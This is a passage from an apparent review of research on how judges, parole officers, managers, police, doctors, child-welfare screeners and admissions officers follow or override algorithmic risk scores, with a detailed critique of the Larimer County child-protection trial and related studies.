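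In the weaker group, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Consistent patterns in how the judges weighed the tool's inputs account for about 0.7 points of that, and patterns in how they weighed the other facts in the case report account for about 0.3. The remaining 2.5 points come from decisions that followed no pattern the model could detect. These judges' main problem was that they decided similar cases differently, not that they had a wrong theory of who is dangerous, which training might correct.

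Both groups worked from the same printed report, usually before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes and in which the judge asked no questions. Besides the tool's inputs, the report includes facts such as the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were harsher than the stronger judges on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more lenient towards people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both the accusation and the officer's note predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges to mental health, drug use and money.

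Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another grave violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate in unrelated cases fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. The rate fell by 5.6 points in the weaker group and did not fall in the stronger group, though the difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance. A screener who has recently closed a report on a child who then died might react the same way, and would probably experience it as caution.

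At the same risk score, the stronger judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. The weaker judges relied more on money bail. Treatment and supervision may prevent some misconduct, in which case part of the stronger judges' lead comes from the conditions they set rather than from better decisions about whom to release.

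The 90% figure should not be applied to a child-welfare hotline, because a screener can ask a caller how she knows what she is reporting. The bail judges questioned no one and had little information beyond a page, most of which the tool had already used. Their records do show, though, that equal override rates can come with very different results.

### Kentucky, where overrides differed by race

Kentucky's records show who gained when judges followed a recommendation, but not whether their overrides were right. From March 2011, a 12-question checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, and judges heard only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* That June, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk.

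Judges often overrode this recommendation. If they had always followed it, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the law's effect on bail decisions by comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had avoided money bail at similar rates before the law. Afterwards, white defendants avoided it about ten points more often, although the recommendation was the same for both.

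Albright's figures suggest that most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When she allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for all defendants. The response to the law was about four points weaker for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black. Another explanation is that judges read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) quotes the economist Megan Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

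Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases in which the tool recommends no money bail. The first works in a county where 5% of defendants are Black and follows the recommendation 50% of the time. The second works in a county where 30% are Black and follows it 30% of the time. Neither judge's rate varies with the defendant's race. Across the two counties, 42% of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with only 33% of Black defendants. An agency that looked for bias only within each judge's decisions would find none, even though defendants in the second county are less likely to avoid money bail.

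It is unclear why the second kind of judge follows the tool less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges if a released defendant commits a crime, because it shifts some of the blame to the legislature, and that judges in more racially mixed counties may expect less of this protection. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. It also found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention once regional trends were taken into account, which fits the view that geography explains most of the gap.

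The idea that recommendations shift blame has some support. The law had also required judges to look at risk levels that some had previously ignored, so Albright made a more careful estimate in 2025 that allowed for this. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. It also made a difference of about 15 percentage points for people facing only a misdemeanour charge and with no risk factors. Judges already knew that these defendants were low-risk, so they can hardly have learned anything from the recommendation.

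Elections seem to affect judges similarly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. A drop in overrides may therefore mean only that overriding has become riskier for the decision-maker.

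### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides in parole are hard to evaluate because they change what happens next. In Georgia, a tool gives each person on parole a risk score from 1 to 10 and uses it to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision. Officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people released on parole from 2013 to 2015 whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. For 15% of them, officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, and for 11% they chose more lenient supervision.

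| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter than the tool | 1,254 | 55% |
| More lenient than the tool | 941 | 63% |

The study also uses differences between officers to estimate the overrides' effects, assuming that parolees were assigned to officers at random. It concludes that stricter overrides reduced rearrests and that lenient ones made no significant difference. Its account of the assignment leaves some doubt, because it describes non-random assignment as a common problem in parole but treats its own historical data as randomised.

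Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that officers knew who was dangerous. The 55% could mean that officers gave extra supervision to people who needed it and that it worked. It could also mean that supervision reduces rearrests for almost anyone, in which case choosing people at random would have achieved much the same. The people singled out for stricter treatment had more arrests for violence than the others but fewer for drugs and property crime. Officers may have been trying to prevent the worst crimes, while the study's outcome measure gives the same weight to an arrest for shoplifting as to one for a stabbing.

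The lenient overrides are more informative, because rearrests should have gone up if officers had chosen badly when they relaxed supervision. There was no detectable increase, and the agency saved staff time, although the sample of 941 could have been too small to detect a small increase.

### Managers who hired against a test

The outcome is simpler in hiring, since an employer can see how long each new worker stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

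Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner than other managers' workers did. A manager might have a good reason to override the test, such as an impressive interview, but if most overrides had reasons like that, these workers should have stayed at least as long. Angelova and colleagues read the shorter stays as a sign that discretion made hiring less accurate, which agrees with their own result for the average bail judge.

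Managers who override often may simply have worse applicants to choose from, so Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared managers who faced similar pools. They also followed some of the green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later, and these workers stayed longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. Bail judges and hotline staff seldom get a similar chance to learn how the people they decided against turn out.

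How long a hire stays is only part of what an employer cares about. A manager may knowingly hire somebody who will leave within the year but is good with angry customers. An average across managers also can't rule out that a few of them interview well. The average bail judge had a poor record, but a minority did better than the tool.

### Spanish police and the VioGén system

Police in Spain rarely override VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of questions about the case, and the software rates the risk of another attack. The rating largely determines how much protection the woman receives. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that officers accepted the software's rating about 95% of the time.

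The same report described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. According to ministry figures in the report, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk later reported further harm.

These figures are alarming, but the ratings may still have carried some information. About 83% of women with active cases had one of the two lowest ratings. If the ratings had carried no information, about the same share of the 98 women killed, or roughly 81, would be expected to have had one too, but only 55 did. The comparison is crude because it sets the active cases of 2024 against women assessed since the system began in 2007. Police protection may also have saved some women with higher ratings, which would make the software look less accurate than it was.

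A 95% acceptance rate means that officers corrected a mistaken rating in at most one assessment in 20. It does not prove overreliance, which depends on what the officers knew. Their incentives are a stronger reason for concern. An officer who raises a rating commits colleagues to patrols and checks, while one who leaves it unchanged can blame the software if the woman is attacked. Albright describes the same protection from blame, but here it favours doing less for the person in danger.

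In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which drops the lowest rating, so every woman who reports violence is rated at least low-risk. This guarantees some follow-up for women the old software would have rated at negligible risk. The change doesn't by itself give officers any more reason to question a low rating when a woman's account contradicts it.

### A test for what emergency doctors know

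The studies of judges and managers compare the quality of people's decisions with that of a tool's. But people can decide worse than a tool and still know something useful that it leaves out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such knowledge and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals, including the 2,893 in their 2024 study.

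The doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The standard tool for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. The researchers counted a patient as having needed the hospital if the patient required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

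The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts, so that no formula using those facts could tell them apart.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision made about the other.
3. Count how many decisions are wrong after the swaps.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

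Suppose two patients match on the nine facts. A doctor admitted one, who then needed an urgent procedure, and sent home the other, who recovered. Swapping the two decisions would create two errors. If doctors were choosing between such patients at random, swaps would remove errors about as often as they created them. If the real decisions had fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have been using something outside the nine facts.

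Most pairs are uninformative, because the doctors admitted both patients or because both had the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap could make a difference in only 44. It made the decisions worse in 42 of them and better in two. If each swap were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 18 billion attempts.

Yet by the usual measure of accuracy, the doctors did worse than simple cut-offs on the score.

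| Who goes to hospital | Patients admitted | Patients needing hospital who were admitted | Decisions that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The cut-off with the best accuracy is unacceptable because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need the hospital. The cut-off of 2 is a credible alternative to the doctors' judgment. About 42% of the patients needed the hospital, so for every 1,000 patients, this rule would avoid about 130 admissions but send home about eight more patients who needed the hospital than the doctors did. Doctors who think sending one such patient home is worse than 15 unnecessary admissions were not wrong to admit so many.

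A person can have information that a tool lacks and still predict less accurately, because they use the shared information less precisely. Suppose the severity of an illness is the sum of a recorded part, which is 0, 4, 6 or 10, and a hidden part, which adds or subtracts 1. A tool that uses only the recorded part is always off by 1. A doctor senses the hidden part correctly but reads the record only as "mild" or "serious", which she treats as 2 or 8, so she is always off by 2. Replacing her with the tool would halve the error, but adding her estimate of the hidden part to the tool's estimate of the recorded part would eliminate it.

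The test treats the outcome as something the doctor predicts but does not affect. However, a patient in hospital is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home, which could make admissions look wiser than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that patients wrongly sent home tend to show up as readmissions. This resolves most of the problem, but it misses patients whose bleeding stopped at home but would have led to a procedure in hospital. The problem is much greater at a hotline, where closing a report makes a later removal less likely.

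A hotline would also have to pair reports with the same score, rather than reports that match on every input. The test would then show whether staff add anything to that tool, though a better tool using the same records might capture what they add.

### Finding the people or the cases

Other medical evidence on overrides is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which found that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients responded to treatment. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Doctors are unlikely to be careless about their own families, so some of those departures probably reflect knowledge missing from the guidelines.

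If only some overrides contain real information, an agency can try to identify either the people who make good ones or the kinds of cases where they occur. Identifying the people is harder than the bail results suggest. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. This would be harder still for a hotline with a dozen or so screeners.

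Looking for the kinds of case where human judgement helps is more promising, because it pools everyone's decisions. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can improve the prediction, and then check whether human judgement can. In a task using chest X-rays, people were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Anyone could identify those patients before knowing their outcomes. Human judgement also added a lot where several models agreed, which is where a hospital might be most tempted to do without it.

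Alur and colleagues applied the same idea to the bleeding patients and reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where it has proved informative and rely on the score in the rest. A child-welfare agency might similarly learn that staff judgement adds a great deal to high scores driven by an absent parent's record and nothing to high scores for truancy. A screener could use this during a call, but knowing that 90% of people override badly would not help her decide which reports to override.

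## Randomised trials in working institutions

A child-welfare agency can learn much more about how staff use a score by randomly choosing which families' scores to withhold from them. The two groups of families will be alike on average, so a large enough difference in what later happens to the children probably comes from showing staff the score. Hospital records are a good source for that outcome because they depend much less on the agency's decisions than removals do. A doctor treats a child's broken arm whether or not the agency screened in the report.

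The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills combined random assignment with hospital records in *Better Together*. Their trial is the best evidence so far that a screening score can make children safer, although the effect is uncertain and hard to explain.

### A voluntary score in Larimer County

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a Colorado county that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. A computer randomly assigned each mother to one of two groups, and her children stayed in that group if someone reported them again.

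Three or four teams, most with four to six members, met each weekday morning. A team first heard the caller's allegations read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked the family up in the tool, which showed scores for just over half of the children and nothing for the rest. The team discussed the report until everyone agreed what to do.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, as in Allegheny and Douglas County. The screen listed each child's score, displayed the highest most prominently, and showed the chance of removal for each score, such as 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The tool relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Staff could already look up nearly everything it used. Unlike most of the Allegheny screeners, they knew what information went into the score, and they had helped design the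 tool.

Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see it. The true rate of use was probably higher, since some teams may have looked at the score without recording it.

### What happened to the children

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills report that hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 16 to 13 per 100 children, when teams had access to the score. Teams screened in about 30% of children with or without it.

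Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29% fall, based on 3,431 children. The paper now uses all 4,681 because the researchers had not registered a plan to exclude children with a short follow-up.

The researchers had registered six kinds of hospital visit as outcomes: urgent or emergency visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance use or exposure, intentional injuries such as self-harm, and visits that a doctor coded as maltreatment. They had also registered a plan to ignore the first 30 days after a report, since an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. But they had not registered a way to combine the six outcomes, and chose the paper's main measure, a "harm index" that averages them, later. An earlier version of the index left out substance use or exposure.

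| Outcome | Change with the score | 90% confidence interval | Registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | −0.034 (21% fewer) | −0.065 to −0.003 | Yes |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 | The six parts, but not the index |
| Visits of any of the six kinds, each counted once | −0.074 | −0.149 to 0.000 | No |
| Diagnoses suggesting maltreatment, ages 0 to 9 | −0.009 (50% fewer) | −0.019 to 0.001 | No, it replaced a registered measure |
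| Child among the worst 1% on the harm index | −0.9 percentage points | −1.4 to −0.4 points | No |

The interval for injuries corresponds to a fall of between 2% and 40%. The more usual 95% interval just includes no change for injuries and just excludes it for the harm index. The share of children who went to hospital at all was almost the same in both groups.

The last row of the table gives the clearest result, which also shows how few children the findings depend on. About 30 of the 2,098 children in the comparison group were among the worst 1%, compared with about 15 of the 2,583 whose teams could see a score. These children scored between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average on the harm index. If a typical one scored six standard deviations above the average, 20 fewer such children would account for nearly all of the difference between the groups.

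Such a difference can arise by chance if a few often-hospitalised children land in one group. That explanation is somewhat less likely here because the two groups had similar numbers of hospital visits in the six months before the first report, and adjusting for those visits and other characteristics hardly changed the result. When the researchers reshuffled the group labels at random many times, about 4% of the reshuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

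Grimon and Mills use the same 20 or so children to estimate the tool's value. At a minimum public cost of $62,500 for each maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. A quarter of the savings would cover the tool's cost. But many of the children may have suffered maltreatment before the trial, and the calculation doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimate of 20.

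Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues, who built the tool, also had a part in the trial. Their research centre handled the random assignment and supplied the scores. The trial belonged to a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the Allegheny tool's developers. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. They received their funding from a Princeton University centre and obtained hospital records that the developers did not have.

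The developers' centre made two mistakes in the random assignment. It overwrote some children's original group assignments, and Grimon and Mills therefore excluded 238 of them. While trying to correct this, the centre moved another 80 children from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that those 80 made no relevant hospital visits, the fall in the harm index would shrink from 0.050 to 0.041 and no longer be statistically significant.

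### Less harm without more visits to high-scoring families

In the comparison group, teams investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, and this barely changed when teams could see the scores. The fall in harm therefore didn't come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Yet the score did predict danger, since children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits in the index.

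Grimon and Mills give several reasons why teams might not follow the score. State law requires some investigations regardless of the family's history and forbids others. Many high-scoring families already had an open case, and the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

These reasons explain why investigations did not rise with the score, but they do not explain why harm fell. The paper's explanation is that teams chose better among children with similar scores. Suppose ten children score 18 and three of them are in danger. One team investigates three of the ten and finds one of the endangered children. Another investigates three and finds two. Both teams have an investigation rate of 30%, but the second protects more children.

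The main evidence for this comes from the children teams screened out. Random assignment gave the two groups the same potential for harm at the start, and the agency did not investigate these children after the first report. If those screened out with the score's help came to less harm, the teams must have chosen safer children to screen out. The harm index for children screened out with the score's help was 0.060 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.033), just short of the usual level of significance.

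Investigators also found more injuries on the children they visited when teams had the score. The rate was about 11%, against 6% in the comparison group. Caseworkers, not hospitals, recorded these injuries, so the finding supports the same explanation with a different set of records.

The sizes of the estimates are harder to reconcile. About 70% of the children were screened out, so a fall of 0.060 among them lowers the average for all children by 0.042. That harm should then have appeared among the children whom teams investigated, unless the visits prevented it. Since the average for all children fell by 0.050, the visits would have had to prevent all of it. An investigation can't be expected to work that well, but the margins of error are wide, so the true effects could be smaller and more plausible.

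Another of the paper's checks is weaker evidence than it seems. Grimon and Mills drew 1,000 random subgroups of children and found that, where harm among screened-out children fell by one standard deviation, harm among all children fell by 0.72. They took this as further evidence that better choices reduced harm. But screened-out children made up about 70% of the sample, so a chance drop of one standard deviation among them would lower the overall average by about 0.7. The check would probably have produced much the same result if the score had had no effect.

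### Did the score free teams to think about the present?

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a long, disorganised family history, so that teams could give more attention to what the caller had just reported. They looked for signs of this in the notes teams typed during meetings.

When the score was available, more notes mentioned siblings or custody (63%, against 59% without it) and more used words about time, such as "new", "current", "prior" or "sober" (69% against 65%). A language-processing model could predict from the notes whether a team had seen a score, but only slightly better than chance.

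These changes fit the paper's account but are weak evidence for it. The list of time words includes terms for the past as well as the present, so a team that wrote more about old reports would also raise the count. The screen gave each child a separate score, so a note-taker may have mentioned a sibling, for example by writing "older child", just to identify whose score it was.

The benefits appeared mostly where help with a complicated history should matter most. Harm fell among children whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", about half of the sample, and hardly changed among the rest. It also fell for reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and hardly changed for those discussed more quickly. Discussions did not become significantly shorter, so teams probably put any effort they saved on the history into other parts of the discussion.

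The paper also contains a mathematical model of how a score could reduce harm. In the model, a team forms an impression of a family that equals the true risk plus random noise, and combines it with the average risk of all families:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

The weight γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of the variances of true risk and noise. If the two variances are equal, γ is 1/2. If a score then halves the noise variance, γ rises to 2/3 and the average squared error falls by a third. Children come to harm when a team underestimates their risk, and large underestimates do disproportionate damage, so reducing the noise reduces the harm.

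This shows how a score could help without anyone following it, but the model does not fully explain the results. If teams had become better at judging overall risk, we would expect them to have investigated high-scoring children somewhat more often, because those children were in more danger on average. The improvement must either have been in judging aspects of risk that the score does not capture or have been too small to show up in the investigation rates.

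Grimon and Mills rule out several other explanations fairly convincingly. Teams did not simply investigate more families or just follow the score. Extra effort because researchers were watching probably does not explain the result either, since teams knew about the trial in every case and discussed families from both groups at the same meetings. Children in the comparison group also did not fare worse on days when teams saw many scores, as they might have if teams had been neglecting families without one.

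The score is also unlikely to have changed how investigators behaved. They could have found it in the meeting notes, but the researchers heard of nobody doing so. Teams opened more preventive cases for low-scoring children and fewer for high-scoring ones, but Grimon and Mills judge that this change cannot explain the fall in harm.

The researchers could not rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's history. In 11% of the cases assigned a score, the team looked for it but couldn't find it, and harm did not fall among those children. This suggests that teams needed to see a score, but the group was too small to exclude a benefit as large as the one in the full trial. Even a larger group could not have shown whether the score had to be accurate, because these teams saw no score at all. To test that, an agency would have to show some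 teams uninformative scores, which would be hard to justify.

Chance remains a plausible alternative to all of these explanations. The results for injuries, the harm index, the choice of families and the content of the notes are all close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the more striking result for the worst 1% came from an analysis that was not registered. The results point in the same direction, but many come from the same children, so a chance difference among those children would affect many results at once.

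### Would the tool do better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool's score alone determined which children were investigated, because the law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They sorted the children whose teams had no score by whether the team chose to investigate and whether this rule would have required it.

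| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| **The team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the upper right favours the tool because it treats every visit the rule would have cancelled as useless. Under these assumptions, the rule can't do worse than staff without a score. The researchers then tried a range of values for the benefit of a visit. For benefits of up to one standard deviation, which they consider the realistic range, children whose teams had the score came to less harm than they would have under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

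The paper concludes that staff and the tool did better together than either would have alone. The trial itself supports the comparison with staff alone. The comparison with the tool alone depends on an imprecise estimate and on the assumption in the table's lower left, which is less favourable to the tool than it seems. That assumption subtracts the same amount from every child's harm, down to a minimum of no visits, so a child ten standard deviations above the average would still be nine above it after a visit that reduced harm by one. If a visit could prevent most of the harm to such a child, the rule might do considerably better than the paper's "best case".

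The rule is also a weak comparison for the teams. It doesn't use the new allegation, so it would close a report of a serious assault on a child from a family with no history. Outperforming it doesn't show that staff would add as much to a tool that could use the caller's account.

Grimon and Mills also considered a less drastic change, in which the county would have to investigate every child above some score. They looked at the children such a rule would affect first, those who scored 20 but whom teams had screened out. When teams could not see the score, these children had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see it, the index was only 0.1 above. Teams with the score had apparently already found many of the endangered children whom a mandatory threshold would catch, so forcing more visits would bring little benefit.

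That conclusion depends on a difference with a p-value of 0.07 among children with a single score. It also treats a child's later harm as a measure of how much a visit could have prevented. If visits can help children at average risk, a mandatory threshold could still do some good, but the benefit might not justify the many additional families the county would have to investigate.

The estimate is relevant to Allegheny's policy of investigating high-scoring families by default. If staff without a score are missing endangered children who would have received high scores, such a default would be better than having no tool. But an agency whose staff already use a voluntary score well would gain less from adding the default.

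### Results for different groups of children

Grimon and Mills report that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, but none of the four reductions is statistically significant. They preregistered the comparisons by race, ethnicity and income, and added the comparison by sex later.

| Children compared with all others | Estimated change in the gap in harm | p-value |
|---|---|---|
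| Black children | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | −80% | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | −55% | 0.17 |

Earlier versions reported a highly significant result for the four groups together. The researchers later traced it to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

The trial included only 170 Black children, just under 4% of the sample, and the county had no record of race for another 29%. Teams without the score screened in Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was an estimated 13 points smaller when teams had the score, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

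The one significant result on race was among children with below-average scores, where the gap in investigations fell by 40 points from a starting level of 43. Some cells in this comparison held as few as 23 Black children. The reduction was no longer significant when the researchers used the full scale from 1 to 20, as they had registered, or when they added information on race from hospital records. The trial therefore adds little to the before-and-after evidence on race from Allegheny, which covers far more Black children.

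Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose to investigate, whether or not the teams saw the score. This estimate needs fewer assumptions because it requires only the scores, without guessing how much visits help.

### Two other trials in child protection

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the highest-scoring children, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

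The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is a less independent measure than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the people earlier callers worried about, so the extra placements could themselves have reduced the number of calls. In Larimer County, the score had no clear effect on either later reports or removals. The two trials therefore suggest that a score could help in different ways, by directing services to the children it ranks highest or by improving decisions among children it ranks alike.

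The third trial was in Douglas County, where Wildeman and colleagues recorded team meetings. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman published its results in 2025. Teams with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no more likely to close low-risk ones. Staff there, like those in Allegheny, may fear missing a child more than making a needless visit. The evidence is only suggestive because the trial had too little statistical power to measure such small changes well.

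An earlier version of the Douglas study estimated that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. At the pace of the recorded meetings, that would save a little over half a minute per report. The researchers also observed that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, as calibrated reliance requires.

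Douglas County randomised which teams saw scores on a given day, while Larimer County randomised which families had scores. A Douglas family reported several times could therefore meet a team with the score one week and a team without it the next. As families returned, more of the comparison group would have had a score at some point, making any long-term benefit harder to detect. Larimer's method avoids this, but if seeing scores taught teams to ask better questions, they could ask the same questions about families without scores, and the trial would understate the benefit.

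The counties also differed in when teams saw the score. Larimer County teams saw it before their discussion, so it could affect which questions they asked, while Douglas County teams saw it after reaching a first decision. If a score helps mainly by directing attention, showing it early should work better. Nobody has tested this by randomising the order and measuring harm to children.

### College admissions and bail

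In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied which score admissions officers saw, whereas most trials compare staff who see a score with staff who don't. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on slightly different past data. The models predicted admission about equally well, but more than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on the model. For each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

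Showing admissions officers the more favourable of two equally good models' scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed widely. The arbitrary choice of model therefore had little effect on an applicant's outcome. Officers also had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of the university's priorities, none of which the models used.

It is less clear whether the officers were using the scores well, because an officer who ignored every score would also pass this test. If a score adds information to the rest of an application, an officer who sees only that score should respond to it at least a little, even though another model might have given a different one. The lack of response suggests that either the scores told officers almost nothing new or the officers gave them too little weight. The experiment can't show which, since there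 is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. It also had no group without a score, so it doesn't show whether having one affected decisions in other ways, such as by changing which applications officers read first.

Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University that examined private information more directly. It estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm lacked. This shows that advisers used their own knowledge, but not how often it led them to the right students.

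In a bail trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) varied whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score of the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. According to Lee and colleagues, providing the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated a single judge. That judge's response is weak evidence of how others would respond, because the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied differed greatly in how well they used a similar tool.

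Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others returned to the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) to test whether the score made the judge more accurate. As in other bail studies, nobody can see how defendants would have behaved under a more lenient decision, but random assignment still allows a comparison of the judge's accuracy with and without the score. It makes the two groups contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without cash bail, so nobody needs to know who they are. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the judge releases 70 in each without cash bail. If 14 of the 70 offend in the group without the score and ten in the group with it, the judge must have imposed cash bail on about four more of the would-be offenders in the second group.

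Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. They also compared the judge with the score alone, which requires considering a range of possible outcomes for the defendants on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model of the time, would have made the decisions less accurate.

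### Comparing the settings

| Trial | What people knew beyond the score | How they received it | Main outcomes | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer County | The new allegation | Optional, before discussion | Hospital visits | Fewer injuries, no more investigations |
| Northampton County | Case records, some of which the score may have used | With the case records, leaving the decision to supervisors | Services, placements and later reports | More help for high-scoring children, fewer later reports |
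| Douglas County | Details of the new allegation | After a first discussion, without having to follow it | Screening decisions | Slightly more high-risk investigations |
| Bail court | What the judge learned in court | As advice | Bail decisions and defendants' conduct | Little change |
| College admissions | Essays, letters and the university's priorities | As advice, with every application | Admission | Little difference between a better and a worse score |

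People kept the final decision in all five trials, so discretion alone can't explain why the results differ. Nor can private information alone, because the Douglas and Larimer teams both knew the new allegation. Larimer's staff had the further advantage of knowing what the tool left out. Grimon and Mills suggest that teamwork may have helped too, but they found no clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams, and Douglas County also used teams.

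The choice of outcome may explain more of the difference than the setting does. If Grimon and Mills had measured only how often teams investigated children with each score, they would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing. The small changes in Douglas County don't prove that the score failed to help children there, because teams could have chosen better within each level of risk without changing the totals. The bail result is harder to explain this way, since that trial also followed what defendants did after the judge's decision.

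## Rules, incentives and designs that change reliance

Managers in Larimer County encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't press them to follow it. Staff at Allegheny's hotline felt more closely watched, and some told Kawakami and colleagues that they followed scores they thought were wrong, for reasons largely unrelated to trust in the tool.

### Pressure to follow the score

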